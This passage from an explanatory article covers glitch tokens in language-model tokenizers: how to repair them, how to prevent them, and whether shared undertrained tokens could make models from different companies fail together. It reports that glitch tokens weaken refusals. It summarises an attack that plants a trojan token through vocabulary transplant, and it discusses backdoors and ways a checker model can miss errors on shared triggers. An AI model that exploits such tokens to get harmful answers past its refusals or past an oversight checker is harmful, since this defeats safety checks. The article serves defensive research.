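1. It finds the ways to spell the token's bytes using only tokens that passed all three tasks. These can come from anywhere in the vocabulary, not just from the glitch token's own merges.
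2. It ranks the candidate sequences with a cheap score and keeps the best eight. The score adds up how often the model failed on each piece and each neighbouring pair in a few extra prompts, plus a small charge for length.
3. It puts each of the eight into full prompts. A candidate has to pass one repeating, one spelling and one counting prompt, and twelve further prompts measure how much it improves on the original token.
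4. It tests the winner on four new prompts. If the winner fails any of them, the program keeps the original token and doesn't try the runner-up.

The measure of improvement in the third step is

*U* = *N*<sub>fix</sub>/12 − 2*N*<sub>reg</sub>/*m*<sub>+</sub> − 0.02*Δ*/8

where *N*<sub>fix</sub> is the number of failed prompts that the model now passes, *N*<sub>reg</sub> the number of passed prompts that it now fails, *m*<sub>+</sub> the number it passed originally, and *Δ* the number of added tokens. Suppose the model originally passed three of the twelve prompts. A two-token replacement that fixes eight failures and breaks nothing scores about 0.66. One that fixes all nine failures but breaks one of the three passes scores only 0.08. The program therefore chooses the first replacement, even though both leave the model with eleven passes. It rejects any candidate that scores 0.05 or less.

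On Qwen3.8, the fix rate fell from 87.5% to 73.8% when Tang and colleagues searched only pieces from each token's own merges instead of the whole vocabulary.

The program stores the accepted replacements in a table. When a user sends a prompt, the original tokenizer runs, and GlitchPatch then replaces any token that appears in the table. "Infrastructure" remains a single token because the tokenizer still has the merge rule for "rastructure".

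### How the four repairs compare

Tang and colleagues tested all four repairs on ten models. The figures below are averages, except for the counts of broken tokens, which are totals out of about 1.6 million normal tokens. The unsafe rates come from testing three of the models with harmful requests. Preparation times are for eight A100 processors.

| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Preparation | Slowdown | Unsafe answers |
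|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.6% | 382 | 2.2 hours | about 9.2% | 21.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.4% | 182 | 4.3 hours | none | 8.8% |
| GlitchCleaner | Gated added module | 70.7% | 713 | 10.4 hours | about 1% | 15.6% |
| GlitchPatch | Input token numbers | 85.1% | 0 | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% | 6.1% |

GlitchPatch scores zero by design because its table contains no normal tokens. Its slowdown figure is based on the assumption that one request in ten contains a token from the table. For those requests alone, Tang and colleagues measured a slowdown of 0.3% to 0.7% in three models.

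A higher fix rate didn't always mean safer answers. GlitchEdit fixed fewer tokens than GlitchCleaner but left only slightly more than half as many unsafe answers. A method that teaches a model to repeat and spell a token may therefore do less to restore the model's refusals.

The ranking needs independent confirmation, because Tang and colleagues developed GlitchPatch, chose the tests and set up the competing methods. GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner both did much worse in these tests than in their original studies. The original studies mostly used older models, but GlitchCleaner was tested on Llama 3.1 8B in both evaluations. Fan and colleagues report that it repaired 95.1% of that model's glitch tokens, while Tang and colleagues report 68.1%.

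The spelling and counting tasks don't seem to explain the gap. Among tokens that models failed to repeat, GlitchCleaner's ten-model average was 68.3%, slightly below its overall result. The prompts may matter more, since GlitchCleaner's original score may have benefited from using the same prompts for training and testing. GlitchPatch has a milder version of this advantage in Tang and colleagues' tests, because it selects replacements using the same three kinds of task, though with different wording.

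Tasks that GlitchPatch doesn't use in its selection are a better test. On the questions about names, sentence copying and code completion described earlier, average accuracy was 45.2% without repair, 46.8% with GlitchProber, 51.9% with GlitchEdit, 57.9% with GlitchCleaner and 67.8% with GlitchPatch. The methods rank in the same order, but even with GlitchPatch about a third of the answers were wrong. Some of these are probably ordinary mistakes that no token repair would prevent.

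The speed measurements also depend on who made them. Fan and colleagues found that Llama 2 wrote 66.3 tokens per second without repair, 62.8 with GlitchCleaner and 11.8 with their own simple version of GlitchProber. They also report that one model's score on school mathematics fell from 40.7 to 11.2 with GlitchProber, though its effect on the other four models was small.

### Tokens that GlitchPatch can't repair

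In Qwen3.8, GlitchPatch left 3,681 of 29,451 glitch tokens unrepaired. For 1,473 tokens (5% of all glitch tokens), it found no suitable sequence of normal tokens that spells the same bytes. Most of these are single bytes or other short units that can't be divided further. For another 5.6%, the best replacement brought too little improvement. About 1.7% received a replacement but still failed the final test.

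The program also skips a token if the model failed all twelve prompts with it, because the formula would then divide by zero. These tokens may be among the most damaged in the vocabulary, but they make up only about 0.1% of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens.

Tokens with more possible spellings were easier to repair. The fix rate rose from 85.4% for tokens with one to three candidate spellings to 98.7% for those with more than 50.

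GlitchPatch also changes only the model's input. It doesn't affect the scores the model gives to tokens when it generates text, so it can't stop the model from producing a glitch token.

### Removing fragments from a finished vocabulary

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, also replace tokens after the tokenizer has run, but they target intermediate fragments and choose them by counting text rather than testing a model. For each token, they count how often it remains in the final tokenized text (*F*<sub>1</sub>) and how often BPE absorbs it into a longer token (*F*<sub>2</sub>), then calculate

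*R* = *F*<sub>1</sub> / (*F*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>2</sub>)

If " includ" remained on its own 10 times and became part of " include", " including" or another longer token 990 times, its ratio would be 0.01. Useful tokens such as "import" and "re" also have low ratios, so Sun and colleagues also check how predictable the neighbouring tokens are. Many different tokens can follow "import", but only a few endings can follow " includ". They remove a token only if it has a low ratio and predictable neighbours on at least one side. By this test, about 10% of the tokens in some widely used vocabularies are leftover fragments.

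When the tokenizer produces one of these fragments, LiteToken splits it into smaller pieces and merges them again without using any listed fragment. For example, the split of " corruptions" changes from " cor" and "ruptions" to " corruption" and "s". LiteToken also removes the fragments from the model's output table, so the model can't write them. Sun and colleagues report that existing models often work with the reduced vocabulary without further training and handle misspellings better.

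LiteToken won't remove every kind of glitch token. BPE never absorbed " SolidGoldMagikarp" into a longer token, so its ratio is 1 whenever the name appears, and LiteToken keeps it. Sun and colleagues limited their study to tokens in basic Latin characters, although they found similar fragments in Chinese.

### Building a better vocabulary

Developers can prevent many of these problems before training the model. Land and Bartolo recommend matching the tokenizer's training text to the model's, and preparing text exactly the same way for the tokenizer, the model's training and its later use. In GPT-2, the tokens for the tab and the carriage return, an invisible character that ends lines in some files, appear to be untrained even though users' text can contain both. Land and Bartolo suspect this is because OpenAI cleaned the training text differently from the text users submit.

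Even when the two collections match, a single repetitive file can still add entries to the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much one document can add to each pair's count. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) tested a related idea for program code, using project repositories instead of single documents. They found that with ordinary BPE, names from one project, such as "PHPFHIR", entered the vocabulary within the first 5,000 merges.

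One remedy skips any merge whose token pair occurs in too few repositories. Another scores each pair by *F* · log *R* instead of by its frequency *F* alone, where *R* is the number of repositories containing the pair. A pair that occurs 1,000 times in one repository scores zero, since log 1 = 0, while one that occurs 300 times across 50 repositories scores about 1,170.

On new Java files, skipping merges found in fewer than 20 repositories increased the number of vocabulary entries in use from 19,585 to 20,741. Compression also improved slightly, from 3.90 to 3.92 bytes per token. Chizhov and colleagues report that their methods substantially reduced undertrained tokens in small language models.

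For web text, a limit per page might not have excluded the r/counting usernames, because they probably appeared on many pages. Counting websites instead of pages would have been more likely to exclude them.

Fragments need a separate remedy because they come from common words, which appear in every repository. Chizhov and colleagues found "verride" and "urrent" among the undertrained tokens that occur in many projects. *BPE Gets Picky* (2024) presents a version of BPE that removes such fragments during tokenizer training and uses the freed vocabulary space for better tokens. Chizhov and colleagues point out that this also changes how the tokenizer must split new text, whereas their own method works with ordinary BPE software.

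Before training the full model, developers can use the encoding and decoding check and the small trial run described earlier. For such a trial, Chizhov and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on two processors each.

Developers of large models may have little financial reason to repair or prevent glitch tokens. Sun and colleagues estimate that useless tokens making up 10% of the vocabulary waste 2.6% of the parameters in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only 0.5% in a 32-billion-parameter one.

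### Models that read bytes directly

A more radical remedy is to drop the learned vocabulary and have the model read raw bytes. This eliminates the merges that create leftover fragments and entries for usernames.

The main drawback of using bytes is that sequences become longer, on average at least four times as long as token sequences, as *Bolmo* (2025) estimates. Its model groups bytes into larger patches internally, so that most of the computation runs on a shorter sequence. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) hypothesizes that much of the advantage of tokens comes from letting a model process more text in each training step for the same computation.

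The inefficiency of modeling bytes may matter less for large models. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) found that models that write from left to right, as most chatbots do, largely overcome it as they grow. The disadvantage persisted in masked diffusion models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a text.

*Byte Language Models* (October 2026) still treats the choice between bytes and tokens as a trade-off that depends on how the model uses its computation. Land and Bartolo noted in 2024 that few developers used byte models, and in February 2026 Sun and colleagues wrote that most models, including the most powerful commercial ones, still relied on BPE. For now, byte models are mainly an option for new designs rather than a way to repair existing models.

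### A separate repair for each model

A GlitchPatch table works for only one tokenizer and one checkpoint, a particular saved version of a model's weights. The two sizes of Llama 3.1 share a vocabulary but need separate tables, because they fail on different numbers of tokens and may handle the same replacement differently. A developer also has to rebuild the table after further training. Tang and colleagues put the time for this at 0.36 to 2.08 hours on eight processors. A company can easily spare that time, but the developer needs access to the model and has to decide to do the work.

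When several developers share a vocabulary, one developer's repair doesn't help the others. Stability AI, Meta and Alibaba would each have to fix " ForCanBeConverted" in their own models, and so would anyone running a copy they had trained further. Correcting the original vocabulary would help only developers who use the corrected version to train new models.

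## Whether a common trigger can arise without an attacker

Nobody put " ForCanBeConverted" into a vocabulary to disrupt language models, yet models from several companies fail on it. It is a common trigger, one input that makes several separately trained models fail, and it seems to have arisen by accident. On its own this is a modest finding, since few people will ever type the string. The more worrying claim is that an accidental trigger could make many systems in daily use fail together. That claim needs five premises:

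1. Separately developed models share vocabulary entries.
2. The same entries are undertrained in several of these models.
3. The strings reach many deployed systems at about the same time.
4. The systems then fail together.
5. Developers do not remove the fault first.

A common trigger exists if several models share a tokenizer entry that is undertrained in each of them. Whether it ever causes a joint failure depends on the other three premises.

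### Shared entries

Many open models reuse vocabularies from other models, as the histories of GPT-2's tokenizer and cl100k show. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) tested how similarly the copies split words that have different American and British spellings. StableLM2's tokenizer splits all of these words the same way as GPT-4's, and the 100,256 entries the two share have the same token IDs. Llama 3.3's tokenizer matches GPT-4's on about 99% of the words.

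Most of the models that reuse cl100k are open models, though. The best-known chatbots now use other vocabularies, so a weak entry in cl100k no longer affects them.

Separately built vocabularies overlap, but the shared entries are probably largely common words, which every model learns well. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that most of the tokenizer families it compared have much of their vocabulary in common, often more than 60%. Two tokenizers can also contain the same entry and still split a text differently. GPT-4o's vocabulary has many strings in common with GPT-4's, but its tokenizer often puts the boundaries elsewhere, so a string that reaches GPT-4 as one token may reach GPT-4o as several.

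A common trigger can therefore arise without an attacker in models whose vocabularies derive from the same original. There is still little evidence that the problem extends to models with other tokenizers, although Tang and colleagues claim that glitch tokens affect those too.

### Undertrained in several models

Land and Bartolo's examples, such as " ForCanBeConverted" in StableLM2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, support this premise, but nobody has published a full list of the glitch tokens these models share.

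The published count for StableLM2 is 138 confirmed tokens, so between one and 138 tokens are confirmed in all three models, or at most 0.14% of the original vocabulary. A looser test would raise this upper limit, but it would also include more tokens that cause only mild problems.

The same entry can also be weaker in one model than in another. Land and Bartolo suggest that a developer who doesn't apply weight decay to the embeddings of absent tokens probably gets milder glitches. A string that badly confuses one model might then cause only an occasional misspelling in another. The premise still holds, because it needs only a few entries that are weak in several models, and fragments and oddly punctuated code labels are likely to be rare in any developer's training text. But several companies' models probably share few severe triggers.

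### How a rare string could reach many systems

The main difficulty for the argument is that undertrained tokens are, almost by definition, strings that hardly occur in a huge training corpus. Such a string is unlikely to turn up in thousands of systems on the same day.

But a string can be rare when a developer collects the training text and become common later. Suppose a widely used program starts writing an obscure label into its error logs, and that label is an undertrained token. Companies that use Llama, Qwen and StableLM models to summarise their logs would all start feeding the label to those models after the same software update. Land and Bartolo raised a similar concern in 2024, writing that robustness to unexpected input matters more as models act as agents that retrieve and process outside data.

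Publicity can also lead people to try the same input on many systems, as happened with the question about the seahorse emoji. A famous glitch token could spread the same way.

A string that becomes common also appears in the training text of later models, which can then learn it. The risk is therefore greatest from when the string becomes common until the affected companies replace their models.

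None of the glitch-token studies discussed so far documents one token accidentally disrupting several companies' systems at once. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a company that finds a garbled word in a summary has little reason to suspect the tokenizer. Still, this premise has the least support of the five.

The rarity of a trigger string matters much less when two models read the same document one after the other, for instance when one summarises an email and the other checks the summary against the email. If the email contains the string, both models receive it within seconds of each other.

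### The same trigger, but different responses

The same input can make several systems unreliable, each with its own error, or make them all do the same wrong thing. An attacker who plants a backdoor usually wants a particular wrong action and trains the model to take it whenever the trigger appears, so every copy of that model responds the same way.

A model's response to an ordinary glitch token depends on the model's weights, not on anyone's choice. Models that fail on the same string therefore usually make different errors, as the different families of GPT-3 models did with " SolidGoldMagikarp".

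An accidental trigger can therefore make several systems unreliable at the same time, but it is unlikely to make them act in a coordinated way. The difference matters when comparing several models' answers. In another invented example, five models copy a customer code from an email, and part of the code is a glitch token for three of them. The correct code wins a vote among the models if those three each write a different wrong code, because the other two still agree, but it loses if all three write the same wrong code.

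Different models sometimes respond to a glitch token in the same way. Models built from the same weights tend to make the same mistake, and a fragment such as "etheless" is likely to lead any model trained on English to the same few words. Two models may also both stop generating text, which looks the same from the outside.

Weakened refusals are a more serious exception. If a glitch token makes several models more willing to answer a harmful request, the request steers them all towards the same kind of harmful answer. But someone has to make that request, so this kind of joint failure usually involves a person with bad intentions, even if the vulnerability is accidental.

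### Fingerprints and planted tokens

Two deliberate uses of odd tokens help mark the limits of the claim. The first is fingerprinting a model. Users almost never type a severely undertrained token, so a developer could train a model to answer one with a set phrase and later use that phrase to recognise copies of the model. The developer chooses this response, even though the token was undertrained by accident. Another company's model with the same vocabulary might also mishandle the token, but it would not have been trained to produce the phrase.

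An attacker can also plant a token in a vocabulary. Developers sometimes combine parts of different models, which may require transplanting one model's vocabulary into another. *The Trojan in the Vocabulary* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could publish a vocabulary with one extra token that has no noticeable effect in its original model but disrupts the model that receives the transplant. In the paper's experiments with open models, further training did not reliably remove the problem.

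| Case | Origin of the trigger | Origin of the response | Models likely to respond alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary glitch token | Accident | Accident | Models built from the same weights |
| Fingerprint | Accident | The developer's choice | Copies of the fingerprinted model |
| Token planted for a transplant | An attacker | An attacker's choice | Models that receive the vocabulary |
| Backdoor in a model's weights | An attacker | An attacker's choice | Copies of the altered model |

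The planted token shows that developers who reuse vocabularies can pass on deliberate faults as well as accidental ones. It isn't evidence that a common trigger can arise by accident, because an attacker created it. Liu and colleagues also found that the embeddings of their planted tokens looked statistically normal among the others, so a search for undertrained tokens, which looks for unusual embeddings, would probably miss them.

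### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose, again as an invented example, that two models each fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1% of 1% of inputs, or 100 in a million. If the same strings cause every failure, both fail on the same 1%, or 10,000 in a million. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail together because they share a faulty part or source.

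Real pairs of models would fall somewhere in between. Let *q* be the failure rate of each model, and *s* the share of its failures that come from strings that defeat both models. If the remaining failures are independent, both models fail on roughly this fraction of inputs:

*sq* + (1 − *s*)² *q*²

The table uses this formula with *q* at 1%.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Inputs on which both models fail | Per million inputs |
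|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 198 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 1,081 |
| 100% | 1% | 10,000 |

Independent failures rarely coincide, so even a small shared cause makes joint failures much more frequent. If 1% of each model's failures come from shared strings, joint failures almost double.

The benchmark results in *GlitchPatch* allow a very rough estimate of the share of failures caused by glitch tokens. These tokens occurred in 1.9% of the questions, and replacing the token corrected the answer in 5 of 489 cases. Multiplying the two rates suggests that glitch tokens cause wrong answers on about 0.02% of questions, which is about 2% of the failures of a model that fails on 1% of inputs. If another model had the same glitch tokens and failed on the same questions, joint failures would roughly triple, from 0.01% to 0.03%.

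This estimate depends on only five corrected answers, and on benchmark questions rather than real documents. It also assumes that the two models' other failures are independent. In practice they aren't, so the models would already fail together much more often than the estimate assumes, and the glitch tokens would make less of a difference.

### When one model checks another

The calculation matters when a company has one model check another's work. Suppose the first model makes an error on 1% of inputs and the checker normally misses 1% of errors. Then 0.01% of inputs lead to an error that the checker misses. But if the same strings cause trouble for both models, the checker may miss far more than 1% of the errors those strings cause.

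Whether the checker catches the error depends on how it misreads the glitch token. In the customer code example, the first model copies the code wrongly, and the checker compares the copy with the original email. If the checker reads the glitch token as a different string, it will probably flag the mismatch, although it might also reject a correct copy. If it treats the token as a blank, as DeepSeek-V3 did with some tokens, it may accept any plausible code. Some of OpenAI's older models failed to distinguish their own wrong output from the original string, which suggests that a checker could fail in the same way.

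A simple program that compares the two codes character by character would catch the error, because it doesn't use tokens. A checker with an unrelated vocabulary would probably catch it too.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses when a model adopts a wrong answer from an outside source. The more plausible the model already finds the answer, the more likely it is to adopt it, so if two sources are wrong equally often, the one whose errors resemble the model's own does more damage. By this reasoning, a false belief that both models have learned is more dangerous to a checking system than a glitch token that causes a different error in each model.

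### Lessons from algorithmic monoculture

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied a similar problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field has the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, examined employers who all rank applicants with one algorithm. Theoretical work on monoculture predicts that such employers are collectively less likely to hire the best applicants.

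In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues warned of outcome homogenization, in which every system rejects the same people. They also studied the hypothesis that models with common components produce correlated results. A tokenizer is one such component, so shared glitch tokens would be a small example of this correlation.

Raghavan has since become more sceptical of these worries. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that with a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people go without a job whether employers use one algorithm or many. An applicant whom one employer passes over may still get the next job, because the top candidate is no longer available. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that in the hiring market it models, monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall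 welfare.

These replies don't carry over well to misread text. When one applicant loses a job, another gets it, but a model that garbles the code on one invoice doesn't make anyone else's invoice more accurate. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their argument changes if every employer hires anyone above a fixed score. Then an applicant has a better chance when employers use different algorithms. Reading a string is more like this case, since each model either reads it correctly or doesn't, and one model's failure doesn't help another succeed.

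### Measured correlations between models' errors

Several recent studies measure how often language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions and measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Excluding the other questions keeps two models from appearing similar just because both are usually right.

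Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of agreement between models that also uses the probabilities each model gives to each option. It is 0 if two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they agree completely. They used it to compare 130 models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) studied shared errors on questions about one country's legal system.

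| Study | Models | Questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face data | 349 | 12,032 | Pairs chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, against 12.7% by chance |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm data | 71 | 14,042 | 60%, against 33.3% by chance |
| Goel and colleagues | 130 | Two general benchmarks | Mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose, even between developers |
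| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 in the combined vote | Colombian law | Models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time |

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors. This weakens the case that newer models will check one another better, though some of the similarity may come from wrong options that are nearly right.

Such correlations limit the value of using several models. In the Colombian study, for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to invite the top quarter of applicants to interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected from independent random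 choices. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the models' rankings were clearly far from independent.

Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges of other models' written answers, without giving them the correct answers. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice versions, which were scored with an answer key, getting 51% to Qwen2.5 7B's 41%. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

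### How much of the correlation comes from tokenizers

None of these studies estimates how much of the correlation is due to tokenizers. Kim and colleagues' analysis of the Hugging Face data includes each model's developer, architecture, size, generation and accuracy, but not its tokenizer. Sharing an architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6. Models with the same architecture often share a vocabulary, so the tokenizer might account for some of the first increase, but they often share training text or weights too. An otherwise average pair with different developers and architectures still agreed about 40% of the time, more than three times the chance rate.

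Goel and colleagues measured the similarity between Falcon3 7B and two models from other developers, first in their base versions and then in the versions trained to follow instructions. The similarity rose from 0.04 to 0.17 with Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.02 to 0.16 with Mistral 7B. The tokenizer can't explain the increase, because instruction training normally leaves a model's vocabulary almost unchanged. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers use similar instruction data.

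*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) came closer to separating the effect of a shared tokenizer from that of shared training text, though it measured the similarity of all outputs rather than of errors. It gave models 250 short prompts and compared their 20 most probable next tokens, scoring the overlap from 0 to 1. To measure how much of the overlap was unrelated to the prompt, it also compared pairs of models responding to different prompts. In these comparisons, pairs with the same tokenizer scored 0.089 on average, and pairs with different tokenizers scored 0.054.

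With this background overlap subtracted, models trained on the same text scored 0.35 even when they had different tokenizers, while unrelated models scored 0.15. Training text therefore seems to affect responses to ordinary prompts much more than the tokenizer does. However, Wu and colleagues removed tokens with unusually long or short output embeddings before the comparison. That filter probably removed some undertrained tokens, so the result can't show what happens when a prompt contains one.

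The best-controlled evidence about tokenizers comes from Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*. They trained 14 models with the same architecture, starting values and mix of training text, but gave each a different tokenizer. They then measured how much accuracy each model lost when they changed the wording, spelling or formatting of easy questions. The average loss ranged from 17% to 27%, so the tokenizer affects how well a model handles unusual text.

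Some of the losses were similar across nearly all the tokenizers. When the questions contained decorative Unicode characters, such as letters in circles, 13 of the models lost between 51% and 61% of their accuracy. The 14th lost 11%, because its tokenizer first converts the decorative letters to plain ones. So models can have trouble with the same kind of input without sharing a vocabulary, and changing the tokenizer can remove most of the problem. These figures are averages, so they don't show whether the models failed on the same questions.

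Researchers could measure how much the tokenizer and the training text each contribute to shared failures by training models on two collections of text with two tokenizers, in all four combinations. They would then count how often each pair of models fails on the same inputs. Altıntaş and colleagues have already covered part of this design by varying the tokenizer while keeping the text the same. The remaining part is to compare models that share a tokenizer but were trained on different text, as happens when developers borrow a vocabulary.

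Until then, glitch tokens look like a minor cause of the measured correlations, because they rarely change the answer to a benchmark question. The Colombian study attributes many of the shared errors to attractive wrong options, which would mislead a model however its tokenizer split the words.

### Whether developers fix the fault first

A shared vocabulary can help developers prevent a joint failure. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that when everyone uses the same algorithm, its faults may be easier to find and remove. Likewise, one search of an open model gives every developer with the same vocabulary a list of strings to test, and they can choose from several repair methods.

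Companies can also act quickly once a string becomes famous, as OpenAI apparently did with " SolidGoldMagikarp" in ChatGPT. A new tokenizer can remove a set of weak entries at once, as apparently happened when Anthropic changed tokenizers between Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.

Other faults last much longer. Successive OpenAI models, for example, had trouble with Chinese spam phrases. Each model also needs its own repair. The premise that developers don't remove the fault first is therefore plausible for obscure strings but weak for famous ones.

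The label in the invented error-log example would be an obscure string until it caused trouble. Someone would then have to realise that complaints about several companies' models had the same cause, which would be harder if every model made a different mistake. So the variety of errors that helps a panel of models outvote a glitch could also delay its repair.
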